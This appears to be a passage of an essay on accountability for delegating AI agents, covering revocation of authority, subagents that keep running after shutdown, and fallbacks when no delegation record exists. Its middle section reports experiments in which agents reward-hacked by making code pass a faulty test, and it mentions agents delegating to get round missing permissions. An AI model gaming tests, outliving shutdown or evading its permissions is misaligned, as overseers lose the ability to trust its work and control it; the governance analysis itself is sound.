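An agent may also configure a new agent instead of training one. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without permission to take an action could set up another agent to take it. They recommend attenuation and also checking authority again before every privileged action. The configuring agent's log should therefore contain the instructions, tools and permissions it gave the new agent.

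### Agents that outlive their authority

An office manager sets up an agent to reorder supplies every month, then leaves the company in June. In July the agent spends another 300 euros.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* makes a delegation depend on the permissions the manager held when making it, not on any gained or lost later. The July order would therefore be valid unless the grant had expired or been revoked. That makes sense if the manager was passing on the company's authority, but not if the permission was personal. The grant should record which kind of authority was delegated. An investigator could then use the dates of the grant, the manager's departure and the order to decide whether the agent still had authority at the time of the order.

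Subagents can also keep running unseen after someone shuts down their parent agent, as Reid and colleagues describe. They recommend that the parent pass the shutdown signal on to its subagents, and that every agent have a maximum lifespan in case the signal never arrives.

Withdrawal gets harder when an agent works for several principals. Suppose a price-watching agent serves both the traveller and a colleague, and the traveller cancels. Stopping every agent below the cancelled handover would also stop the colleague's search. A system that checks only one company's records may miss a subagent at another company that should have stopped.

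*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) avoids both errors by withdrawing authority only from agents whose every path to a trusted starting point used the cancelled handover. It lists every agent reachable from a trusted starting point through valid handovers, removes the cancelled handover, and lists them again. Agents that appear only in the first list lose their authority.

The test covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents. In all 320 cases where a shared agent still had authority from another parent, VERA preserved that authority, while the simpler method of stopping everything downstream revoked it. These were test workflows, so they don't show how often companies' agents share subagents.

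If the traveller and the colleague cancel together, software that handles cancellations one at a time may still revoke nothing, because it finds each time that the other grant keeps the agent authorised. The rule also requires only one valid path, so it doesn't suit actions that need everyone's approval. If only the traveller cancels, the agent keeps its permission to search and could continue the traveller's task under the colleague's grant. Requiring each request to name its path, as *Agent-ZTA* does, would expose that.

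### Influence without delegation

An agent can also change what another agent does without giving it a task or authority. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

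When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one (59 of 172) still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 did their own work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12%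 in that later round.

The network results are weaker evidence of cause than the smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. In the networks, Vaid placed the first cheater but did not decide who would have cheating neighbours later, and exposure and cheating both grew over time. None of the 3,055 submissions on the networks' second problem was a cheat, so cheating spread on only one of the two problems. All the networks used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

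Now suppose agent 112 cheats after reading agent 111's code, and both have perfect delegation records. Agent 112's chain leads back to its principal, and every instruction along it forbids cheating. Agent 111 isn't in that chain because it gave agent 112 neither a task nor a permission. An auditor would correctly conclude that agent 112 broke its instructions, and might replace it. But the replacement and agent 111's five other neighbours could still see the code that prompted the cheating.

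To find this cause, the auditor needs a record of what each agent read before it acted. PROV can store this record separately from the delegation chain. However, Surapani and colleagues warn that the resulting graphs become large, and suggest keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Each of Vaid's networks would need 1,146 reading links per round, six for each of the 191 agents.

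Evidence that an agent read something doesn't prove that it affected what the agent did. Comparing texts may not help, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code. If exposure caused the entire difference between the 44% and 2% cheating rates, it would account for about 95% of the cheats by exposed agents, but no log could show which ones.

The log should show whether the same instance continued or a new one took over, because seeing a cheat accepted had a larger effect on agents that continued. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

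The Hugging Face intrusion raises a similar question, because the agents shared methods on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly the methods spread. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun.

### What to do when there is no chain

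A service or a court sometimes has to decide before anyone can complete the record. Each of the four main fallbacks places the burden on different people.

| Fallback | What it achieves | Cost to open systems | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default responsible party, such as the account holder | Someone answers for the harm | People who run their own agents may face claims they can't afford | The victim of a stolen key may have to prove the theft |
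| Refusing requests without a chain | Unidentified agents can't act through that service | Agents from certified companies gain an advantage | Harmless requests fail |
| Limits on further delegation | The number of hops or subagents stays small | Small specialist services may lose work at the end of long chains | Complex tasks stop or need new approval |
| An explicit "unknown" entry | Investigators can see the gap | Very little | Someone who suffers harm may have nobody to claim from |

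A default party is most useful where it already controls the credential. TripHelper's deployer can reasonably answer for an undeclared subagent that used its key, and agent 112's operator can reasonably answer for a cheat that agent 112 copied. The rule is harsher on the student with the laptop. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which courts or regulators would consider whether people who run their own agents used identifiers and logs. This would give the student a reason to keep records without requiring a company's permission to run the agent.

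Refusal gives the strongest protection but does the most damage to openness. The same paper warns that refusal could push people towards a few certified deployers, which may log too much or serve some users badly, such as speakers of less common languages. *Delegation Rights* (2026) notes that a complete ban on automation can block valuable new ways of working. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) distinguishes refusing agents from forbidding customers to share accounts, because a friend who borrows an account might otherwise have paid for one, whereas an agent is not a lost customer. Refusal can also make records worse if users respond by letting agents work under their ordinary logins. Chan, Ezell and colleagues would limit the requirement to dangerous tools, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens.

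Limits on delegation help with runaway subagents but not with the three café owners or with agents that copy a neighbour. Liu and Yu point out that whoever checks a limit on the number of subagents must also keep a running count for each parent. This is difficult when the subagents deal with different companies.

Recording "unknown" is the easiest fallback and the only one that excludes nobody. The gateway designed by Mishra and Sharad already does this, but not for actions that bypass it. However, a company could write "unknown" whenever the truth was inconvenient. One remedy could be modeled on the financial code for a pending allocation, which marks information that someone still has to supply. A purchasing service could have until delivery to replace "pending" with each café's share, and have to pay for the coffee itself if it didn't. A permanent "unknown" does little harm for a price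 search, but before making a payment, the service should at least know which account holder will be responsible for it.
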